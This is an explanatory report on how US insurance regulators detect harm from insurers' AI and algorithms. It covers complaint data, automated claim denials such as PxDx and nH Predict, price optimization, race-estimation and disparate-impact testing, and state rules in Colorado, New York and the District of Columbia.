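Insurers file a Market Conduct Annual Statement whether or not anyone has complained. It covers how many claims they paid or closed without payment, how long those claims took and how many policies they cancelled. The NAIC's *Private Passenger Auto Data Call & Definitions* (2026) also covers lawsuits and the complaints that customers sent directly to the company. Two named people must attest that the figures are accurate. Insurers have until April 30, 2027 to file their 2026 data, so regulators may not see the effects of a model that went wrong in January 2026 until fifteen months later.

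The car insurance statement does record some automated decisions. A company has to report whether it uses "digital claim settlement" and name the vendors that supply the data and algorithms. For damage to vehicles and other property, it then divides its claims into three groups:

- In a **digital claim**, software assesses the damage and produces the settlement with no human involvement, and the claimant accepts the result without adjustment.
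- A **hybrid claim** starts as a digital one, but a person becomes involved in the appraisal or settlement at some point.
- A **non-digital claim** is any other claim.

Analysts can compare how quickly each group's claims are paid and how often they close without payment. But the definition of a digital claim makes the digital group look better than it is, because a claim moves to the hybrid group if the customer objects to the software's offer and an adjuster steps in. The digital group therefore consists of people who took the first offer. If someone accepts $800 too little because she doesn't know what the repair should cost, her claim counts as a quick, undisputed digital settlement.

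The categories also miss much of the AI in the claims process. If an adjuster approves a denial that a language model recommended, the company might report the claim as hybrid or non-digital, depending on how it reads the definitions. The breakdown leaves out bodily injury and medical payments. The statement has no item for fraud scores or pricing models, and the nearest underwriting items concern telematics, the driving data that insurers collect from cars and phones.

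The NAIC's *Market Conduct Annual Statement* (2024), a summary of reporting changes, sets three conditions for what life insurers report as "accelerated underwriting". A predictive model or machine learning algorithm must limit or replace a human decision, the company must use non-medical data from a third party, and the purpose must be to underwrite life insurance by predicting an outcome. A model that rejects applicants based only on their application forms and medical records fails the second condition, so the company doesn't count it. Regulators therefore can't use this item to find out how many applicants a machine rejected.

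### What has to happen before someone complains

A person complains only if she knows that something bad happened to her, suspects that the company was at fault, and thinks reporting it is worth the trouble.

A homeowner whose claim is wrongly denied knows about the denial because the insurer sends a letter, and the thousands of dollars she must spend on her kitchen make it worth an afternoon to file a complaint. It is harder for her to suspect that the denial was wrong. The letter gives a plausible reason, that the leak was gradual, and she has no way of knowing that the insurer's model produces the same reason for everyone with her type of pipes.

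A price that is slightly too high is much harder to detect. Suppose a rating model overcharges 50,000 drivers by $40 a year, for a total of $2 million. Each driver sees the price but not what it should have been. Those who compare quotes will probably switch insurers rather than complain. Even a driver who discovered the error might not bother to complain about $40. Price differences between groups are even harder to notice, because they appear only when someone compares thousands of customers.

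If a model does not show someone an advertisement for a cheaper policy, she cannot tell that she missed it. Like the beneficiaries in the death-file cases, she does not know she has anything to complain about.

Complaints are a reasonable signal of large, visible harms but a poor one of small or invisible harms. A low complaint index might mean that a company treats people well, or that its customers can't see how it treats them.

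### How few people contest a denial

Few people challenge a denial even when they receive one. The best figures are for individual health plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. In 2024 insurers denied about 85 million claims for in-network care, and customers appealed at least 262,982 of them, or about three in every thousand, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Insurers upheld 66% of the denials that people appealed, so appeals reversed only about one in a thousand of all denials.

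Some of this silence is harmless. Administrative problems, such as duplicate claims or missing information, made up 25% of the reasons insurers gave for denials. But many people also don't know their rights. In a 2023 survey by KFF, a health policy research organisation, only 40% of insured adults, and 34% of those with marketplace plans, believed they could appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

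Appeals are more common in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of the people on Medicare. These plans often require prior authorization, which is the insurer's approval before treatment. In 2024 patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of denied requests, and 80.7% of those appeals overturned the denial, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. One likely reason for the higher appeal rate is that the patient is still waiting for care and the doctor has a reason to help.

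Together, the two percentages mean that appeals overturned about 9% of all denials. The 80.7% rate can't be applied to all denials, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Nobody knows how many of the denials that weren't appealed would have been overturned.

Appeals also go to the insurer, so the state insurance department doesn't learn of them unless it collects the figures. The annual statement for health insurance includes figures on denials, prior authorization and appeals. State regulators receive the full data, but the public gets only a limited national summary.

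### PxDx and nH Predict

Journalists brought the two best-known cases of automated health insurance denials to public attention. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. PxDx checks whether the treatment on a bill matches the patient's diagnosis, and doctors could sign off on the mismatches in batches. Cigna described PxDx as simple sorting software that helps it pay doctors faster.

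A House committee asked Cigna for information that May, and patients sued in July. Their lawsuit alleges that Cigna rejected hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual review that California law requires, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The judge agreed with Cigna that three of the plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Even with lawyers and a national news story to work from, these plaintiffs couldn't establish that the software had handled their claims, and an ordinary customer writing to an insurance department has much less information.

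Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that in March 2025 the judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them, but let the lawsuit continue. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposed October 29 as the date for the plaintiffs to request class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. The court had set the trial for November 30, 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

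In 2023, STAT exposed nH Predict, the UnitedHealth algorithm mentioned earlier (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). The tool predicts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. A proposed class action filed that November alleges that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used nH Predict to deny care to people in Medicare Advantage plans. UnitedHealth's Optum division denies this. A spokesperson told Becker's that the tool is only a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions.

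Social media posts about the case often say nH Predict has a "90% error rate". That figure comes from the plaintiffs' allegation about the share of appealed denials that were overturned, so, like the 80.7% above, it can't be applied to all denials.

The federal government regulates Medicare Advantage, so state insurance departments have little authority over its coverage decisions. In February 2024 the federal Medicare agency told insurers that they could use algorithms to assist with these decisions but had to base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. That October, a Senate subcommittee published an investigation of denials by Medicare Advantage insurers. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) summarizes the investigation as finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth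 and nH Predict in 2019. The increase doesn't prove that the algorithm caused the denials or that they were wrong. But a regulator who tracked denial rates by type of care could have seen the increase without knowing about nH Predict.

Federal law also overrode several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims. The surviving claims are contract claims that depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to produce the records of its internal AI Review Board, and documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgement. The court did not order the release of the model's data, rules or source code, because it did not consider them relevant to a contract claim. A market conduct examiner can request the data behind a model even if it isn't relevant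 to a contract claim.

The lawsuit is also slow. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to request class certification and expects the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, four years after it began. In August the two sides were still arguing about whether UnitedHealth had waited too long to raise a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). By comparison, California adopted the final report on its examination of State Farm within eleven months of ordering the examination.

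### What notice and outcome reporting would add

Complaints still have advantages that no other source has. They cost a department little, arrive all year, and come from outside the company, whereas the annual statement consists entirely of the insurer's own figures. Complaints can also reveal a fault that no regulator thought to ask about.

For finding faults in AI, the text of complaints is probably more useful than the count, and a few complaints can be enough if someone reads them. In the earlier plumbing example, a faulty model wronged 2,000 people a year. If they complained as often as marketplace customers appeal, the department would receive about six letters. Six letters would hardly change a large insurer's index, but an analyst who read them might notice that all six homes had the same pipes. The examiners would then know which files to sample.

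Telling customers about AI would help them recognize when it may have affected a decision. The NAIC's draft AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (2026) asks insurers whether they track complaints that result from AI and how they tell consumers that they use it. A notice would be most useful if it came with the denial and explained what the software did, which facts it relied on and how to reach a person who can change the decision. A general sentence about AI in a policy booklet would add little. The insurer could also match each complaint against its records of which models handled the file, so that nobody has to rely on the customer's guess about whether AI was involved.

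Notice that software was involved in a decision is more valuable where the law limits what software may do. Kwei's *Use of AI for Utilization Review Denials* explains that Maryland law requires a physician to make any decision to refuse care and, since 2025, has not allowed AI to "deny, delay, or modify health care services". A patient there who learns that software was involved can ask which physician made the decision.

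MACPAC, which advises Congress on Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, wants similar protections. Its *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) accepts that automation can speed up approvals but notes concerns about bias and incorrect denials. MACPAC recommended that a qualified person review every denial based on medical necessity and that states require disclosures from Medicaid health plans, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA (2026)). KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has asked Congress to override many state AI laws, so state rules of this kind may not last.

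Outcome reporting can reveal problems even if customers suspect nothing. Maryland publishes a dashboard of refused care and formal grievances that anyone can filter by company and type of service. A sudden rise in one company's refusals for one service would be visible whether a new model, a new manager or a new policy had caused it. The marketplace data also show large differences that need explaining, with insurers' denial rates ranging from 3% to 36%. But the most common reason for a denial was "other", at 36%, and KFF found that the federal government had not yet used the data to oversee insurers, without which publishing them achieves little.

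A report would have to compare prices with expected costs to identify the overcharged drivers, because denial rates don't show overcharging. The department could identify the person who never saw the advertisement only if the company kept a record of everyone its model considered, including the people it passed over, and let the department examine it.

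## Unfair discrimination and how it is tested

Insurance law has long judged whether a price is fair by comparing it with what the customer is likely to cost the insurer. People use the word "discrimination" both for prices that fail this test and for differences in what Black and white drivers pay on average, but these are separate issues.

### Four meanings of discrimination

Insurers discriminate in the ordinary sense whenever they charge a driver with three crashes more than a driver with none. The law forbids only unfair discrimination. Under two NAIC model rating laws, which the NAIC's *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015) quotes, this exists when, practical limitations aside, "price differentials fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses". If *C* is a customer's expected cost, including expenses and a normal profit, and *P* is the price, then for any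 two customers the rule requires, at least roughly, that

*P*₁ − *P*₂ = *C*₁ − *C*₂.

This is the actuarial meaning. Three others concern protected characteristics such as race:

- **Disparate treatment** means treating people differently because of the characteristic itself, for example by using race as an input.
- **Proxy discrimination** means using a permitted variable that stands in for the characteristic. Such a variable loses much of its power to predict cost once an analyst takes race into account.
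- **Disparate impact** means a materially worse result for a protected group, whatever the insurer intended and whatever variables it used. The insurer can usually defend the practice by showing a legitimate need for it, and a challenger can respond that a less harmful practice would meet the same need.

Suppose two drivers each have an expected cost of $900. Their insurer charges one $900 and the other $1,080 because the second is less likely to shop around. Another insurer uses a score that predicts cost accurately but raises one racial group's average premium by 15%.

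| Meaning | $900 and $1,080 for the same cost | Cost-based score that raises a group's average by 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Unfair, because the $180 reflects no difference in cost | Fair, if the score is accurate |
| Disparate treatment | No, unless the insurer used race | No, unless the insurer used race |
| Proxy discrimination | Only if shopping habits stand in for race | Only if the score predicts cost mainly by standing in for race |
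| Disparate impact | Depends on which groups shop around | Yes, unless the insurer can justify the score |

Prices can't both match expected cost and be equal on average across groups whose average costs differ. Suppose the average expected cost is $900 in one group and $1,035 in the other. To equalize average premiums, the insurer would have to charge some people in the second group less than people in the first group with the same expected cost. Disparate impact law eases this conflict by letting the insurer justify its prices by cost. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how strong the insurer's proof of that justification has to be.

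### Price optimization

The driver who pays $1,080 is a simple case of price optimization. The insurer estimates what each customer will cost, then uses a second model, fitted to past quotes and renewals, to predict how likely each customer is to accept a given price. Software then searches for the prices that best serve a target such as profit or customer retention. The NAIC's white paper cites a 2013 survey by Earnix, which sells such software. In that survey, 45% of large insurers said they used some form of price optimization, but state regulators had received few rate filings that mentioned it.

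Maryland acted first. In October 2014 its regulator declared the practice unfairly discriminatory and gave insurers until January 1, 2015 to stop and file new rates. By mid-November 2015, fourteen more states and the District of Columbia had taken a position or, in New York's case, opened an inquiry. The NAIC then recommended that two customers with the same risk profile pay the same premium for the same coverage. It listed four things that, at a minimum, should not affect the price:

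- how sensitive demand is to price
- the customer's tendency to shop around
- adjustments meant to retain an individual customer
- the customer's tendency to ask questions or file complaints

The item on complaints matters for market analysis because if an insurer charged more to customers who don't complain, a complaint index couldn't detect the overcharging.

The same-profile rule has a loophole because the NAIC defines a risk profile by the characteristics in the insurer's own rating plan. Suppose the software finds that drivers aged 60 to 65 rarely switch insurers, and the insurer raises the factor for that age band. Everyone in the band still pays the same premium, so the rule is satisfied even though they all pay more than it costs to insure them. The NAIC partly closes the loophole by also recommending that rating plans be based on cost. An examiner would therefore need to compare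 the price the insurer chose with the one its actuaries calculated from cost, and ask the insurer to explain any difference.

Some price differences are legitimate. The NAIC accepts that cost estimates are uncertain and that an insurer may phase in a large increase over several renewals. It suggests that regulators ask what the model is designed to maximize or minimize, and within what limits. The question is also worth asking about almost any deployed AI, because a system designed to maximize profit may use the same inputs as one designed to predict cost.

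Consumer groups argued that price optimization would mainly hurt minorities and people on low incomes, who they believed shopped around less. The evidence was mixed. In a 2015 survey by the Insurance Research Council, 21% of households with incomes below $20,000 had shopped for car insurance in the past year, compared with 26% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. But Black respondents were the most likely to have shopped, at 33%, and Hispanic respondents the least likely, at 22%. Based on those figures, a surcharge for not shopping could raise Hispanic drivers' premiums and lower Black drivers' premiums relative to the average, but it would violate the actuarial rule no matter who paid it.

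Price optimization became an issue again in 2026. In September, Texas reminded insurers that the practice is illegal, one of five measures that Governor Greg Abbott had ordered, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *TDI issues guidance to safeguard consumers from discriminatory pricing* (2026). The governor's office promised enforcement against companies that fail to comply in *Governor Abbott Reminds Insurers of Price Optimization Ban Under Texas Law* (2026). West Virginia's commissioner issued a similar warning in October. *Is Price Optimization Raising its Head Again?* (Rabb, 2026) reported that she did not explain what had prompted it, and that the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, said no US property and casualty insurer was engaging in the practice. If that is right, the earlier bulletins may have worked. But the NAIC found no generally accepted definition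 of price optimization, so the denial is hard to check without seeing the models.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

Testing for racial disparate impact requires knowing each customer's race, which insurers generally don't ask for. Colorado's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021), the best-known state law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms, does not require insurers to collect this information.

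Analysts therefore estimate race. A common method is Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). It begins with the racial make-up of people who share a surname, then adjusts for the first name and the place where the person lives. For each race *r*,

P(*r* | surname, first name, location) ∝ P(*r* | surname) × P(first name | *r*) × P(location | *r*).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The analyst calculates the right-hand side for every racial group and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

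Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white. A woman with this surname has a first name that is twice as common among Black people as among white people. The weights are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for Black and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for white, which gives a 75% probability that she is Black. But the share of all white people who live in her neighbourhood is three times the share of all Black people who do. This raises the white weight to 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, equal to the Black weight, so the probability that she is Black falls to 50%.

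The formula assumes that the three clues are independent of one another within each racial group, which is only roughly true. It is also least accurate for people who don't live among others of their own race. For example, it will probably rate a Black family named Miller in a mostly white suburb as most likely white. An analyst can use the probabilities as weights or assign each person to the most likely group. For the woman above, the second method would be about as reliable as a coin toss.

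### The adverse impact ratio and how it can fail

The simplest test statistic is the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

A common benchmark, which comes from federal guidelines on hiring, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning.

Suppose an insurer approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants. The true ratio is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75, so the insurer should fail. But the analyst sees only inferred groups, and each of them contains 20% of people from the other group. The observed approval rates are

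- inferred Black: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 64%
- inferred white: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%

The ratio is now 64 ÷ 76 = 0.84, and the insurer passes.

If a share *e* of each inferred racial group belongs to the other group, the observed gap is (1 − 2*e*) times the true gap. When *e* is 20%, a true gap of 20 points appears as 12 points. An analyst who knows *e* can recover the true gap by dividing 12 by 0.6, but measuring *e* requires a sample of customers who have stated their own race.

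This correction works only if the errors are unrelated to approval, which is doubtful when location influences both. Suppose the two groups are the same size and BIFSG mislabels a fifth of each. The insurer approves 80% of the Black applicants whom BIFSG labels white and 55% of the rest, so the overall rate for Black applicants is still 60%. It approves 55% of the white applicants whom BIFSG labels Black and 86.25% of the rest, so the overall rate for white applicants is still 80%. The analyst sees rates of 55% and 85%, a ratio of 0.65 instead of the true 0.75, so the same share of mislabelled people now makes the gap look larger than it is.

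An examiner shouldn't treat a pass or a fail near the benchmark as conclusive. The American Academy of Actuaries supported Colorado's effort to prevent unfair discrimination, but the first of its key recommendations on the state's draft testing rule concerned the use of BIFSG, a method that estimates people's race and ethnicity from their names and where they live.

### Regression with controls

The ratio compares everyone in one group with everyone in another, even if they bought different policies. A regression asks whether a gap remains among similar customers:

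premium = *a* + *b*₁ × Black + *b*₂ × Hispanic + *b*₃ × Asian or Pacific Islander + controls + error

Each race variable equals 1 for people in that group and 0 for everyone else, with white customers as the baseline. The coefficient *b*₁ is the estimated difference between what Black and white customers with the same control values pay. For a yes-or-no outcome such as approval, analysts use logistic regression, which models the probability of a yes.

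The choice of control variables can decide whether a test finds discrimination. If the analyst leaves out claim history, a real difference in cost may look like discrimination. If the insurer sets prices with a credit score and the analyst controls for that score, much of the price gap between groups may disappear, because the analyst has treated the disputed variable as a legitimate explanation.

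Testing whether a score acts as a proxy for race requires data on customers' actual losses. Suppose each step down in the score predicts $100 of extra losses. If that figure falls to $40 when the analyst adds race to the regression, most of the score's predictive power came from its association with race. If it stays near $100, the score predicts losses largely independently of race.

### Colorado's unfinished test

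Colorado's 2021 law covers race, sex, disability and several other characteristics, and applies to marketing, underwriting, pricing and claims. It targets "external consumer data", such as credit scores, purchasing habits and home ownership, and the models that use it. The law's definition of unfair discrimination includes using data or a model that correlates with a protected characteristic and produces a disproportionately negative outcome for people who share that characteristic, if the outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses.

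The last condition makes the law less strict than a simple ban on disparate impact. If a score raises a group's average premium by 15%, the insurer probably complies if the group's losses are also 15% higher, but probably doesn't if they are only 5% higher. The law doesn't set how close the two figures must be.

The law defines an algorithm as a process that "informs human decision making". An AI agent that denied a claim with no person involved might fall outside that definition, although the separate definition of a predictive model could cover it.

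Regulation 10-1-1, which carries out the law, took effect for life insurers in November 2023. Its extension to car and health insurers took effect on October 15, 2025 (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*, 2025). Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), an insurer must keep a version-controlled inventory of its external data and models, explain material changes, and monitor models for drift, meaning a change in performance over time. It must also give people who complain enough information to take meaningful action against an adverse decision. A company officer must attest to compliance or submit a plan to correct the problems.

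These records are useful to an examiner, who could learn from the inventory which version of a model was running when the insurer set a price. But the regulation does not expressly require the insurer to keep a working copy of the old version. The regulation's framework for detecting unfair discrimination covers only race, although the 2021 law covers many protected characteristics.

The testing rule was supposed to come separately. In 2023 the state released a draft for life insurance, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, which set out these steps:

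1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race with BIFSG, as Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander or white.
2. It runs a logistic regression on approvals and a linear regression on the premium per $1,000 of cover. It may control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. It stops if no racial difference is statistically significant, meaning a *p*-value below 0.05. It also stops if the difference in approval rates is under 5 percentage points, or if the group's premium rate is less than 5% above the average for all policies.
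4. Otherwise it fits each model twice, with and without the race variables, and compares the coefficient on each piece of external data. If a coefficient changes at all, the draft deems that variable unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must remedy the problem.

Using both significance and size is sensible, because a very large insurer can have a statistically significant gap that is too small to matter. But a small insurer could have a serious gap and stop testing early because the gap isn't statistically significant. An insurer that approved 70% of 50 Black applicants and 80% of 500 white applicants would have a 10-point gap, but without other controls the *p*-value would be about 0.10. BIFSG errors also make the size threshold less effective by shrinking the measured gap. With the 20% mixing described earlier, a true gap of 8 points would appear as 4.8.

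The premium threshold is also odd because it compares the group being tested with an average that includes that group. If the group makes up half of the customers and pays 8% more than everyone else, it pays only 3.8% more than the overall average, so the insurer can stop testing.

Steps 2 and 3 omit factors that the law treats as relevant. The permitted controls exclude medical history and any measure of expected deaths other than age, gender and tobacco use, so a premium gap that reflects a real difference in expected losses could still trigger step 4.

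A deeper problem with Step 4 is that its regression models the insurer's decisions rather than customers' losses. Suppose a premium is a fixed formula of ten variables, one of which is a near-perfect proxy for race. A regression that contains all ten variables in the right form reproduces the formula exactly. Adding race doesn't improve the fit or change any coefficient, so the proxy passes. If the form is slightly wrong, adding race can shift coefficients for reasons unrelated to discrimination, and the draft allows no margin for that.

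Colorado has not adopted a testing rule. The Colorado Division of Insurance excused life insurers from describing their tests in the annual reports due in December 2024 and December 2025. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* explains that the bulletin the state reissued on June 10, 2026 also covers car and health insurers and stays in effect until the state adopts a rule. So five years after the 2021 law passed, Colorado insurers had to document how they govern their models but did not have to report whether those models discriminate. The commissioner can still examine any insurer's models under that law, but examiners would have no official test to apply.

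### New York's guidance

New York's Department of Financial Services adopted Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 on July 11, 2024. Tam and Potesky (2024), in *AI in Insurance Update*, say it sets out what the department expects of insurers that use AI or external consumer data in underwriting and pricing. It also covers health maintenance organizations and the state's own insurance fund, according to Foley (2024), but not claims.

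Under the letter, insurers have to document a three-step assessment (Alston & Bird, 2024). The insurer first checks whether the system has a disproportionate adverse effect on similarly situated customers or on a protected class. If it does, the insurer looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. If it finds one, it must still search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would reasonably meet its business needs. The letter suggests several statistics, including the adverse impact ratio, but sets no pass mark.

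| | Colorado's 2023 draft | New York's 2024 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance covered | Life | Most types |
| Statistic | Two prescribed regressions | The insurer chooses |
| Threshold | *p* below 0.05, and 5 percentage points or 5% | None |
| After a bad result | Test each variable and remedy the problem | Justify the effect, then look for a less harmful alternative |
| Legal status | Still not adopted in June 2026 | Guidance on existing law since July 2024 |

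New York's approach is already in place, and the letter has no expiry date. Its search for alternatives is also better designed than Colorado's comparison of coefficients, since two models can predict cost about equally well but have quite different effects on a protected group. However, two insurers with identical results could choose different statistics and reach opposite conclusions. Examiners can easily cite an insurer for having no assessment, but it is harder to cite one that wrote an assessment and accepted its own explanation.

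### The District of Columbia's car insurance study

The District of Columbia's Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB) ran the test itself. It had already used a market conduct examination to review particular insurers' pricing models, and found that they worked as intended but could not determine whether they caused unintentional bias. It then examined the whole market, using data from 23 insurers for 2019 to 2021, and released a draft report in May 2024 (DISB, 2024).

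The final report, DISB's *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, covers policies with one driver and one vehicle, which make up 64% of the District's car policies. DISB inferred race with BIFSG and had help from O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing.

| Inferred race | Average annual premium | Compared with white drivers |
|---|---|---|
| White | $705 | 1.00 |
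| Asian or Pacific Islander | $722 | 1.02 |
| Hispanic | $849 | 1.20 |
| Black | $1,031 | 1.46 |

Black drivers paid $326 more than white drivers on average. DISB then ran a linear regression that controlled for factors including age, gender, type of policy, driving record and claim history. A gap of $271 remained, so the controls explained only about a sixth of the original $326.

DISB recognized that controlling for everything in an insurer's rating plan would completely explain that insurer's premiums. It therefore accepted a factor as a control only if an ordinary customer could understand a plausible explanation of how it affects losses, or if DISB did not expect it to correlate strongly with race. DISB had no data on credit-based insurance scores or discounts for homeowners, both of which may explain part of the remaining $271. It set no threshold for an acceptable gap.

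The report also found that Black drivers' average losses were 2.38 times those of white drivers. Their premiums were only 1.46 times as high, so they paid less relative to their losses than white drivers did. Overheads explain some of this difference, because part of every premium pays for expenses that don't rise with claims. But to explain all of it, overheads would have to make up about two-thirds of the average white driver's premium, which is implausible.

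By the actuarial definition, the study gives no evidence that insurers overcharged Black drivers as a group. It does show a large disparate impact, which the insurers may or may not be able to justify. Group averages can also hide unfair prices for individuals. A careful Black driver with a low credit score may pay far more than she costs to insure, even if Black drivers as a group do not.

DISB wrote that there was no evidence that Black and Hispanic drivers are riskier behind the wheel, but it also acknowledged having no data on driving skill by race, which weakens that statement. It did find that these drivers had more infractions, but it did not know why. Carrier Management reported that the study's authors accept that higher losses and poorer driving records help explain the premiums.

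The study is still one of the best precedents for auditing deployed AI by examination. DISB compelled data from every insurer in the market and measured an effect that the insurers had apparently not looked for, since none indicated in their answers to DISB that they had checked whether their rating factors correlated with race. But the work was slow. DISB held its first public hearing on the plan in June 2022 and published the final report in November 2024, almost three years after the last policies in the data.

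### The dispute over disparate-impact tests

Insurers' main argument is that a fair price matches risk. The Casualty Actuarial Society's principles support this argument, since under them a rate is not unfairly discriminatory if it is an actuarially sound estimate of expected future costs. NAMIC, which represents mutual insurers, said in response to the District's report that race plays no part in offering or pricing coverage. It called the study's methods flawed and said that, even so, the results did not show unfair discrimination against protected groups.

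A related argument is that customers who cost less to insure would pay for equal premiums. Suppose the groups with average costs of $900 and $1,035 are the same size, and the insurer has to charge everyone the average of $967.50. People in the cheaper group overpay by $67.50. If some of them leave for a rival or buy less cover, the average cost of the remaining customers rises, and so must the price. This problem is serious for life insurance, which people can decline to buy, but less so for car insurance, because most drivers must have it and a rule that binds every insurer leaves no cheaper rival to switch to.

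Insurers also object to the practical burden. Morelli reports in *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance* that in 2023 Brian Bayerle of the American Council of Life Insurers called Colorado's approach "extremely prescriptive" and said its first draft rule appeared unworkable. That draft covered governance, not testing, but the testing draft was at least as detailed, and the flaws in its variable test suggest that insurers had reason to worry.

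Consumer advocates answer that a variable can predict cost and still be a poor basis for a price. Consumer Reports' *Memorandum of Support for SB 21-169* (2021) criticized insurers for varying prices according to "highly questionable socioeconomic data" on credit history, education and occupation. The Consumer Federation of America's *Landmark Washington Report on Unintentional Bias Finds Racial Premium Gap* (2024) called for changes in the District and noted that drivers there must buy insurance. Advocates can also cite price optimization as a good reply to the claim that insurers simply charge for risk, since many large insurers were apparently willing to base prices on other factors.

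An insurers' representative told Congress that studies connect credit scores with hard braking and hard acceleration. DISB replied that it would accept hard braking itself as an explanation for higher premiums, because anyone can see why it leads to crashes. DISB thinks an insurer that uses credit scores as a stand-in for braking should have to show that the score's value in predicting losses outweighs its role as a proxy for race, but it has not yet designed a test for that.

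The insurers are right that a premium gap alone doesn't establish unfairness, as the District's loss figures show. But that is a reason to add losses to the test rather than abandon it. An examiner could calculate premiums and losses for each inferred group, as DISB did, and then identify which variables raise a group's premiums by more than its losses. Colorado's statutory definition already suggests such a test, though the state's draft rule did not follow it.

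### Claims handling and *Huskey v. State Farm*

Cost is a much weaker defence for treating customers differently when an insurer handles claims than when it sets prices. A 19-year-old may fairly pay more for cover than a 50-year-old, but if hail destroys both their roofs, the insurer owes each of them what the policy promises.

*Huskey v. State Farm* tests how discrimination law applies to claims handling. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued the insurer in federal court in December 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which allows suits based on disparate impact. She alleges that State Farm's automated fraud screening subjects Black homeowners' insurance claims to more suspicion and delay. In September 2023 the judge dismissed parts of her suit but let a disparate impact claim continue.

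The complaint relies on a 2021 survey by the polling company YouGov and a research centre at New York University's law school. They questioned 648 white and 151 Black homeowners in the Midwest with State Farm policies. Black respondents were 39% more likely to report having to submit extra paperwork, and 20% more likely to have dealt with State Farm employees at least three times before the company settled the claim. White respondents were almost a third more likely to have had their claims processed within a month.

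Because respondents stated their own race, the survey avoids the errors of BIFSG. Outsiders could also conduct it without the company's cooperation. But it relies on people's memories, and with only 151 Black respondents, the exact size of each difference is uncertain. The percentages above also don't account for the kind or size of the loss, and a burst pipe may need more paperwork than a broken window. Above all, respondents could not know whether software had caused the delays they described.

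A market conduct examiner could fill most of these gaps. The claim files contain the dates, amounts and causes of loss for every customer, and the examiner could infer race from names and addresses. She could then compare delays for similar hail claims and check whether the racial gap was larger among claims the fraud software had flagged.

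## What examiners now ask about AI

To find out whether State Farm's fraud software treats Black homeowners' claims differently, an examiner would first need to know that the software exists, which claims it scored and what it recommended. Insurers' yearly data filings have no item for fraud scores, so the examiner has to ask for this information. The NAIC's Model Bulletin of December 2023 helps by listing the records that insurers should be ready to produce, and its draft AI Risk Evaluation Supplement provides forms for insurers to fill in.

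### The Model Bulletin and the AIS Program

When a state insurance department issues the Bulletin, it reminds insurers that existing law covers decisions they make with AI and describes how it expects them to manage the technology. The Bulletin creates no new duties. The NAIC wrote that it did not aim to prescribe specific practices or documents, and that insurers may show compliance by other means. An insurer that ignores the recommendations therefore does not break the law by doing so, unless its state has made similar requirements binding, as Colorado has. But the insurer may struggle to convince an examiner that its decisions are lawful.

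Fred Karlinsky, a lawyer at Greenberg Traurig, told the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) in June that 25 states had adopted the Bulletin. This group of state regulators drafts the Supplement.

The Bulletin's main recommendation is that every insurer keep a written AIS Program setting out how it controls its AI systems. Senior managers who answer to the board should be responsible for it. The Program should cover each system from design to retirement, whether the insurer built it or bought it, and every use from marketing to claims. The insurer should keep an inventory of its predictive models, check the data behind them, test the models for drift, set rules for keeping records and tell affected consumers that it uses AI.

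The insurer decides how strict these controls need to be. It should consider the type of decision, the possible harm, the role people play in the final decision, how well it can explain the result to the customer, and how much it relies on third parties' data and models.

In an investigation or examination, the department may ask for records that include:

- the written AIS Program, evidence that the company adopted it, and a description of any AI it leaves out
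- inventories and descriptions of the models and systems that could lead to unlawful decisions about consumers
- the source, quality and age of the data behind a particular model, and the insurer's analysis of bias in them
- the measurements and thresholds the insurer uses to control that model
- the results of validation, testing and audits, including checks for drift
- contracts with vendors and the insurer's checks on them

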